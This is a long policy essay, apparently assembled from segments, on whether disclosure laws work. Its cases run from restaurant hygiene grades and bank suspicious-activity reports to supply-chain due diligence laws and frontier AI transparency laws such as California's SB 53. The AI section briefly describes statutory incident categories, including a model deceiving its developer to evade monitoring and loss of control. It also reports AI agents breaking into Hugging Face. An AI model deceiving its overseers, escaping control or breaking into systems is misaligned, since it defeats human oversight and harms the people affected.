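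Fung, Graham and Weil's 2007 comparison of disclosure systems gives that reply some support. Of the eight policies for which they had good evidence, they rated corporate financial reports, mortgage lending data and restaurant hygiene grades as highly effective. They rated nutrition labels, the toxics inventory and workplace hazard warnings as moderately effective, and notices of plant closures and hospitals' reports of medical errors as ineffective. The successful policies gave people facts they already wanted, when they were making a decision and in a form that fitted their habits. A diner who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, for example, but a worker who learns of a plant closure can do little about it. Under the successful policies, companies could also see how their customers or investors were reacting, and had a reason to respond.

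Privacy policies and licence terms fail most of these conditions, so the two camps disagree less about them than the titles of their work suggest. The camps disagree mainly about how often a law can meet the conditions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that legislators will keep a notice simple, because each new complaint gives them a reason to add another line.

Another reply is that the readers who matter most are intermediaries rather than ordinary people. Analysts read company accounts for investors, and community groups read mortgage data for borrowers. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection data allow such intermediaries to check how well a food safety programme works and to explain the results to consumers. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a test on Yelp, a website where people look up restaurants. When Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions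 fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A pop-up alert for the worst kitchens produced a further 9% fall and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also recommend intermediaries, including product testers and customer ratings, but they expect the market to supply them. The market often does when outsiders can test a product or describe a meal. Reviewers cannot see a restaurant's refrigerator or a bank's rejected loan applications, so they need a law that produces that data.

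Publishing information in a form that software can read does not always lead consumers to use it. In the early 2000s, programmers developed a standard that let browsers compare a website's privacy policy with the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor note that most people did not know it existed. The Federal Trade Commission made more effective use of privacy policies. No federal law required most companies to have one, but the commission could take action against a company that broke the promises in its published policy. A policy could therefore restrain a company even if almost no customers opened it.

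### The restaurant grades

Both sides relied on the Los Angeles hygiene grades. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2010 draft accepted that they had made restaurants cleaner.

The policy began after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings in November 1997. The county's governing board voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now they also issued a letter grade on a card to go in the window. Cities within the county could choose whether to require the display, and most required it within a year.

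Besides the 20% fall in hospital admissions, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores can also rise when inspectors become more lenient, but the fall in admissions suggests that the kitchens did improve. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

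They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. In *TMI?*, a 2015 review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb questioned why grades seemed to have prevented more illness in Los Angeles than in other places.

Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle when they calculated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they added laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous, to the longer run of hospital data. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella but 1,701 confirmed cases.

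Much of the salmonella outbreak in Southern California before restaurant grading began came from a single large egg ranch. Health officials in five counties warned people about raw eggs, and producers introduced stricter safety measures, including testing and vaccination. These efforts probably explain why salmonella then declined across the region. In 1998 the rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

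Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered Jin and Leslie's reply in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. They argued that a comparison with central and northern California did not account for the outbreak, which had been concentrated in the south. When they added two earlier years of data, which included the outbreak's peak in 1994, they found no evidence that grading had affected admissions.

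The revenue result still suggests that diners used the grades. The higher inspection scores are now harder to interpret, because the hospital data no longer rule out leniency by inspectors as the explanation. The original health claim still appears in some places. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, an undated page that encourages local officials to adopt grading, links the Los Angeles programme to a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions. That figure comes from a related 2005 analysis in which Ho and his co-authors found the same problems.

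### Banks that report too much

Government agencies can also receive more information than they can use. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or another crime. They normally have thirty days to file, and they may not tell the customer. A bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal, but reporting an innocent customer costs it only the paperwork, since the law protects banks that file.

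Előd Takáts, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, analysed the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). In his model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. A moderate fine makes the bank report the suspicious transactions. If the fine is too high, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it thinks are probably innocent. The government then receives more reports but learns less from them, because it can no longer tell which transactions the bank found suspicious.

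Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to prepare and the fine for missing a criminal is $50,000. The bank gains by reporting any transaction with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being criminal. With a fine of $5 million, that threshold falls to one in 100,000. Suppose the higher fine raises the number of reports from 200 to 2,000, and the number that involve real crimes from 50 to 60. An agency with time to investigate 100 reports, chosen at random, would expect to find 25 crimes under the lower fine and three under the higher one.

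Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason to hold back the weakest ones. His evidence was that American banks filed many more reports as fines rose, while money laundering prosecutions fell. The pattern fits his model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the terrorist attacks of 2001.

The Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, from casinos, brokers and money transmitters as well as banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed nineteen large banks that had filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among those that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and the figure leaves out most uses of the reports, because investigators usually search the database for a suspect's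 name without the bank ever hearing about it. A 2020 GAO audit estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports, including reports of large cash transactions, in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure counts investigators who used any report, so most reports could still go unread.

In October 2025, the Treasury and the banking agencies tried to reduce defensive paperwork by telling banks that they did not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

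### When the reader is an official

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case does not apply to regulators. Officials cannot hand a decision back to an adviser as a patient can, they have staff to read for them, and they see the same kind of report often enough to learn what it means. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. The low readership of licence terms and privacy policies is therefore weak evidence about whether an agency will use the reports it receives.

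The accumulation problem does affect agencies too, though an agency can do more about it than a shopper can. It can raise a reporting threshold, require a standard format or hire analysts. Whether it does depends on its budget and powers, which the legislature may not have considered when it created the reporting duty.

Defensive reporting especially harms rule-making. Officials writing a rule need to know how common a problem is and which companies have it, and defensive reports distort the evidence on both. A cautious bank that reports every doubtful payment will look worse than a careless one that reports few. Investigators are less affected, because they can search millions of reports for a suspect's name. Heavy penalties for failing to report may therefore help investigators while making the totals less useful to rule-makers.

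The conflict-of-interest experiments apply only partly to disclosure to regulators. An agency that audits reports and punishes false ones can deter some of the exaggeration for which the coin-jar advisers faced no penalty. But a company that has told its regulator about a hazard may feel less obliged to remove it, as those advisers felt less obliged to be honest. Most participants in the original experiments were students, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how companies would act.

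The argument about politics applies most directly, because it concerns lawmakers. Disclosure laws cost little and offend few people, whether the reports go to an agency or to consumers. An agency that needs a new statute to act on its reports may therefore have to persuade legislators who think they have already dealt with the problem.

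## From supply-chain statements to due diligence duties, 2010 to 2026

### When "we do nothing" was a lawful answer

Lawmakers sometimes follow a disclosure law with a duty to act, as European lawmakers did for forced labour and other abuses in companies' supply chains. The first laws, in the United States and Britain, required companies only to describe what they were doing about such abuses. France, Germany and the EU later required due diligence, which means companies must look for, prevent and remedy harm in their operations and supply chains.

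California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, passed in 2010, covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million, according to the California State Auditor's *Tropical Forest-Risk Commodities* (2024). Each company must state on its website how far, if at all, it checks its supply chain for slavery and trafficking, audits suppliers, makes direct suppliers certify that they obey local law, holds its own staff to a standard, and trains its managers. A company that does none of these things can comply by saying so, according to Kelley Drye's *California Enforces Transparency in Supply Chains Act*.

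Section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 works in much the same way. Companies with a turnover above £36 million must publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken against slavery, according to the Ethical Trading Initiative's *ETI welcomes Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee's report*. The Act expressly allows a company to state that it has taken no steps.

In Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress used securities law to impose a narrower duty. Companies that file with the SEC and whose products need tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold must ask whether these minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. If the minerals may have come from there, the company must investigate further and file a report. A company that finds its purchases paid for violence faces no sanction (*US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says*).

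### What the audits found

In 2024 California's auditors checked a random sample of 95 companies from the state's list of those covered by the Act. Only ten complied. Another 59 had posted nothing, and 16 had posted disclosures that broke the rules, for instance by leaving out a required topic. The auditors could not find a website for the other ten.

The real compliance rate may be somewhat higher, because tax officials compile the list from tax returns and cannot be sure that the Act covers every company on it. The list was also missing fourteen of the top 25 American retailers and manufacturers, although more than half of them had posted a disclosure.

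The law worked better while the attorney general's office enforced it. In 2015 and 2016, the office warned 61 companies that it believed were breaking the law, and all of them eventually complied. The office has not checked since. It moved its staff to lawsuits against the federal government, and officials assumed that the list hardly changed from year to year. The Act provides for court orders but not fines.

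Outsiders cannot easily check compliance themselves. Tax secrecy keeps the list of covered companies confidential, so a campaigner who finds no statement on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law. California also has no central register where people could compare statements. Many statements carry no date, so a company that says it is "beginning" to audit its suppliers may have written that ten years ago.

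British statements had similar faults. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Large listed companies did better, though the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting, found in 2022 that about one in ten of the hundred it examined had no statement. The Act does not prescribe what a statement must contain, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that this undermined the transparency the Act was meant to create, according to techUK's *House of Lords Committee publishes inquiry findings*. Charles Russell Speechlys' *A critical reassessment of the Modern Slavery Act* quotes the committee as calling the Act "too limited to have a significant practical impact".

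These audits are good evidence that the statements could not inform shoppers or regulators. But because the audits assessed only paperwork, they cannot show whether companies with better statements bought from better factories.

### Conflict minerals and the people who mined them

Section 1502 had a more ambitious purpose. Armed groups in eastern Congo made money by controlling mines or taxing miners, and Congress hoped that manufacturers would stop buying from those mines once they had to trace their minerals.

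GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last report Congress required on the conflict minerals law, estimated that 62% of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 could not determine where their minerals came from. The duty had also weakened. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to say their products had not been found "conflict free" violated the First Amendment. Since 2017, SEC staff have said they will not recommend enforcement action against companies that leave out the description of their due diligence, though the staff's position does not bind the commission.

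GAO compared the parts of eastern Congo most exposed to the law with less exposed parts, from 2004 to 2022. It found no reduction in violence after the law passed. In the average exposed territory with small gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% from its earlier level.

The likely explanation is that armed groups had a reason to leave tin, tantalum and tungsten and fight over gold. Miners extract the first three along with rock that helps buyers identify where the minerals came from. Gold is easier to separate and melt, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the law's reach. Bok Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that once companies began filing reports, conflict became less likely in territories with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with gold mines. The law seems to have changed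 the trade in the three traceable minerals, but armed groups could still get money from other sources.

Much of the harm fell on miners. In September 2010, two months after Congress passed the law, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces, and many buyers stayed away after he lifted the ban the following March. Jeffrey Bloem estimated in 2023 that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%. He suggests that some may have joined armed groups because they lost their income. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, who studied the years before 2013, found more looting of civilians, perhaps by armed groups that had lost mining revenue. In 2016, Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated that infant deaths in villages near the affected mines rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase so large that it needs confirmation from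 other data.

It is hard to say how much of this the American law caused. GAO followed the earlier research in defining the exposed area partly by where the Congolese ban applied, so the law's effects are difficult to separate from the ban's. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, also began fighting in one of the three provinces in 2012. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings. The evidence that the law and the ban together hurt miners is fairly strong, but it remains uncertain how much of the violence either caused.

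The EU drew on this experience for its own conflict minerals law. The Commission proposed a voluntary scheme in 2014, but the European Parliament insisted on a binding one. Since 2021, importers of the same four metals have had to carry out due diligence. The law covers conflict areas worldwide, which gives buyers less reason to abandon a single region.

### Duties to act

France was the first country to impose a broad due diligence duty across industries. Its 2017 law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment by their subsidiaries and established suppliers. People can sue for damages if they suffer harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

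Germany tried a voluntary approach first. In 2016 the government set a target that half of all companies with more than 500 employees should have human rights checks in place by 2020, and the parties that formed a coalition in 2018 agreed to legislate if companies fell short. A government survey in 2020 found that only 13% to 17% met the standard. The Bundestag passed a due diligence law in 2021, which took effect in January 2023. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Argumente und Forderungen für den Erhalt und die Stärkung des Lieferkettengesetzes* (2026), a campaign paper, notes that companies had previously made only voluntary commitments. The link between failure and law is unusually clear because the government had set the test in advance, although the failure was that of a voluntary programme rather than a disclosure law.

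The US Congress went further for one region, Xinjiang in western China. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 blocks imports of goods made wholly or partly there unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labour. In 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make listed companies disclose their links to Xinjiang, but it never became law. The evidence for the import ban came mainly from former detainees, researchers and Chinese government documents. Companies' supply-chain statements contributed little, so disclosure did little to bring about the ban.

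### Failed disclosure as evidence

The European Commission left the clearest record of rule-makers using the poor results of disclosure to justify a due diligence duty. Large EU companies had reported on human rights and the environment since 2018 under a 2014 directive. In 2020 the Commission published a study, led by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, that compared four options: no change, new voluntary guidelines, a new reporting duty and a due diligence duty. Just over a third of the companies that answered its survey said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts. Most respondents that did any due diligence on suppliers checked only their direct suppliers.

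In February 2022 the Commission proposed a binding directive. It argued in the accompanying impact assessment and explanatory memorandum that voluntary action had not brought broad improvement. Reporting had helped a little, it said, but most companies still did not adequately consider the harm in their supply chains.

This documented use is unusual because the Commission could make its case from how little the reports had changed, whereas EPA needed the figures in factories' reports to rank polluters. But poor reports can show that a reporting duty did not work without showing how much harm companies cause or whether a stricter duty would prevent it. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that reviews impact assessments, twice gave this one a negative opinion, partly because it thought the Commission had not shown the scale of the problem.

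### Rana Plaza and the campaigns

The main rival explanation is the April 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories in Bangladesh. It killed more than 1,130 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026). French legislators introduced the first version of their bill later that year and cited the disaster in support of it, so it probably explains the French law better than any company report does.

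Yet British companies had also bought clothes from Rana Plaza, and two years after the collapse the UK Parliament passed a law that required only yearly statements. The disaster therefore explains little about why another country imposed a binding duty, and still less about the EU's proposal, which came almost nine years after it.

Campaigners kept the issue under discussion in the meantime. French charities and unions supported the bill through more than three years of parliamentary delay, and German groups formed a national alliance in 2019. The Commission's public consultation drew more than 470,000 responses, most of them through organised campaigns. These groups cited companies' thin reports among their arguments, so it is hard to separate the influence of the campaigns from that of failed disclosure.

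Britain and California also had campaigners and ample evidence that their laws worked badly, but neither adopted a general due diligence duty. Evidence of failure seems to have mattered where a government already wanted a binding rule and had the votes to pass it.

### The EU cuts its directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive entered into force on 25 July 2024. In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the Commission proposed to weaken it in its "omnibus" package. The 2024 elections had moved the European Parliament to the right, and governments were worried about the cost of regulation. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position with far-right votes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2025. The changes took effect on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*).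 Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* describes the new penalties, liability rules and dates.

| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Highest fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | No more than 3% |
| Victims' claims for damages | EU-wide liability rule | Left to each country's law |
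| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could have faced a fine of €100 million or more under the original directive, but now risks at most €60 million. The new thresholds removed about 70% of the companies covered, leaving 2,907. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to review whether the rules on liability and penalties were effective, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), so a later legislature may have less evidence for judging those rules.

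The same package cut the number of companies covered by the EU's sustainability reporting law by about 90%. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can now decline some information requests from companies that still have to report. The due diligence directive had not yet applied to any company, so neither its supporters nor its opponents had results to cite, and the opponents argued mainly about cost and competitiveness.

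Some European lawyers want national governments to go further than the directive requires. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that they should let victims sue even though the directive no longer requires it. The United States is pressing for weaker rules. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, reports that a third of the corporate groups still covered have their headquarters outside the EU, and that the EU undertook in a trade deal with the United States to ensure that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. By August 2026 the US government wanted the EU to exempt foreign companies, according to *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026). In November American trade associations told Senate leaders that the directive threatened the US economy and US sovereignty (U.S. Chamber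 of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026). García Esteban also notes that Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand are adopting their own forced-labour bans and due diligence laws.

### Germany's retreat

Germany's law was still in force in August 2026, but the government had agreed to weaken it. In September 2025 the coalition settled on a bill that would abolish companies' duty to report and sharply reduce the penalties, according to *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register by the campaign network CorA-Netzwerk. Companies would keep their due diligence duties, but outsiders would lose the easiest way to check whether they comply.

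The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026 and had not voted on it by August. In July the coalition went further and decided to adopt the EU's rules without additions, a change it planned to make in the autumn. This would leave only about 150 companies under the law, according to van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*. Grabosch (2026), in *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a memorandum for campaigners, argues that European and international law limit how far Germany can weaken its existing protections.

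Enforcement has already declined. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* found that the department responsible for the law had 101 posts on paper but only 38 people working on supply-chain checks. In an internal letter, the economics ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work. A binding duty depends on enforcement staff as much as a disclosure law does, and a minister can reduce that staff without a vote in parliament.

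### Where statements survived

The House of Lords committee that criticised Britain's statements in 2024 found that the country had "fallen behind". It recommended a due diligence law and a ban on imports made with forced labour, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Modern Slavery Act*. The government committed to neither in its reply that December, according to Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords Select Committee report*. It preferred to improve its guidance and its online register of statements, which remains voluntary. On import bans, it said it was still evaluating existing measures.

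British governments have delayed even modest changes. In 2020 ministers promised to make the content of the statements compulsory, and in 2022 they announced a bill that never appeared. In 2025 the government began a wider review of how it regulates companies' conduct abroad. Many large British companies already have to meet stricter rules in other countries, which may have reduced the pressure for a British law. However, the EU has now weakened some of those rules.

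California has responded to weak disclosure by requiring more of it. Amundsen Davis' *What Employers Need to Know About California's New Social Compliance Audit Law* describes AB 3234, a recent state law that requires employers to publish what their audits find about child labour. The law applies only to employers that choose to have an audit, so a company that fears the result can avoid disclosure by not having one.

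## Frontier AI transparency laws as a way to gather evidence, 2023 to mid-2026

### The evidence dilemma

Investigators had documented forced labour long before any government made companies publish statements about it. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models have less evidence, because the disasters they fear most, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes its developer's control, have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

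In a 2025 report that Bommasani and colleagues quote, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called this problem the "evidence dilemma". A rule made early may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared", and if models improve suddenly, there may be no time to write a rule.

A disclosure law seems to let lawmakers gather the missing evidence at a lower cost than most substantive rules. Whether this is better than passing a rule immediately depends on how reliably the reports reveal danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model will cause $100 billion of damage, and a rule costing $10 billion would prevent it. Passing the rule now costs $10 billion whatever happens, while doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 billion. Lawmakers could instead spend $1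 billion on a reporting duty and pass the rule only if the reports reveal a danger. If the reports have a 90% chance of revealing a real danger in time, the expected cost is $4.8 billion. At 30%, it is $15.6 billion, which is more than the cost of passing the rule now. The calculation also assumes that lawmakers act on the reports, which earlier disclosure laws give some reason to doubt.

### From a veto to a disclosure law

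The federal government tried mandatory reporting first. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on the training and safety tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which consisted largely of substantive rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have decided which models the law covered as technology changed. Fines for causing harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

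Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked three scholars to lead the group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

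Bommasani and colleagues looked for lessons in industries that had hidden what they knew. Researchers at ExxonMobil had forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was dangerous, but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should make AI companies publish what they know about risk, and should have outsiders check it.

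The tobacco case also supports sceptics of disclosure. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer, so lawmakers already had evidence. The federal disclosure law that followed required one mild sentence on each packet and helped to block stricter rules by displacing stronger state measures.

The California Report also relied on what AI companies had disclosed voluntarily. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. The legislature then cited the California Report in the findings of SB 53, its replacement for the vetoed bill. The legislature's use of company disclosures is therefore documented, but it was indirect, the disclosures were voluntary, and the result was another disclosure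 law.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. To reduce opposition, legislators had dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

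### What SB 53 makes companies report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table follows the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

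| Information | Who provides it | Who sees it | What can be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed yearly | Large frontier developers | The public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones summarise their risk assessments | The public | The same |
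| Critical safety incident report, within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to lawmakers or other agencies | The whole report, from public records requests |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Large frontier developers | Emergency Services staff who need to know | The whole summary, from public records requests |
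| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | Any report to the state, from public records requests |
| Yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowing, from January 2027 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | The legislature and governor | Identities, trade secrets and security details |
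| Yearly recommendations on whom the law should cover, first due by January 2027 | Department of Technology | The legislature | Nothing specified |

SB 53 is slightly more than a disclosure law because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced privacy policies on the same principle. The state does not set how safe a model must be, and a developer can relax its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

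SB 53 standardises the topics a company must cover but not the measurements. Each company chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, so the frameworks may be hard to compare. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly noted that the documents companies already published with new models varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others.

Outsiders will also struggle to check the accuracy of what companies publish. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of safety records, whereas SB 53 requires a company only to describe what it has redacted and keep the unredacted version for five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower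 provisions are therefore important, and they are fairly strong. A covered employee can report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The summaries of internal use may contain the most valuable evidence, since companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Yet while the Act lets officials send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, it has no provision for forwarding these summaries, and the yearly reports do not have to cover them.

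The yearly reports may reveal little if incidents are rare. Because there are only a handful of large developers, officials might have to omit most details of a single incident to keep the company anonymous. The Department of Technology's recommendations cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. SB 53 does not require any official to advise the legislature on whether to mandate particular safety measures.

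FDA can respond to a safety signal by ordering a study or changing a label. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can review an incident and pass it on, but it cannot impose such measures itself. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of the Act. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

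The revenue threshold departs from the advice of the California Report, which warned that small companies can build influential and risky models. Business groups quoted that warning when they asked for changes to the bill. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the computing threshold missed the latest models from China's DeepSeek, which a federal test had found far easier to manipulate than comparable American ones. At the time, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, though other major companies' models would soon do so.

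### What counts as an incident

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that was already publicly available elsewhere.

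The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and exfiltration means theft)
- harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes real
- "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

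Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If thieves copied a company's most powerful model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the theft would not be reportable under the first category. Five separate AI-run cyberattacks that each destroyed $300 million of property would cause $1.5 billion of damage, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold. An early test of the definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

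Singer and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that this high bar reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments less able to prevent future harm. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, so this concession comes from someone sympathetic to the law. The high bar is a serious weakness in a law meant to gather evidence, because developers don't have to report most kinds of incident until the harm that lawmakers hoped to anticipate has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but only if the event meets one of the four definitions.

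### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected SB 53 to help the bill's supporters, who could ask New York to at least match it. SB 53 probably did help them get a law, but it also gave Hochul a milder law to copy.

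New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with fifteen days in California, so officials will hear sooner, but often before the company knows what went wrong. Business groups had argued that even fifteen days might be too short to establish the facts. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish a yearly report, so specialists will review the information.

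Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly outside audits, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from their bill. Audits should make companies' statements more reliable, but will not make them easier to compare if each auditor checks a company only against that company's own framework.

The EU's AI Act combines disclosure with substantive rules. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August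 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It gives them between two and fifteen days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

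European regulators therefore receive more evidence than California's and can do more with it. But the public may see less, because companies send their full safety documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. The EU can also impose much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

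### Whether gathering evidence delays rules

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. They were answering a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others, who said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper et al. point out that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that regulation might affect and had not listed them.

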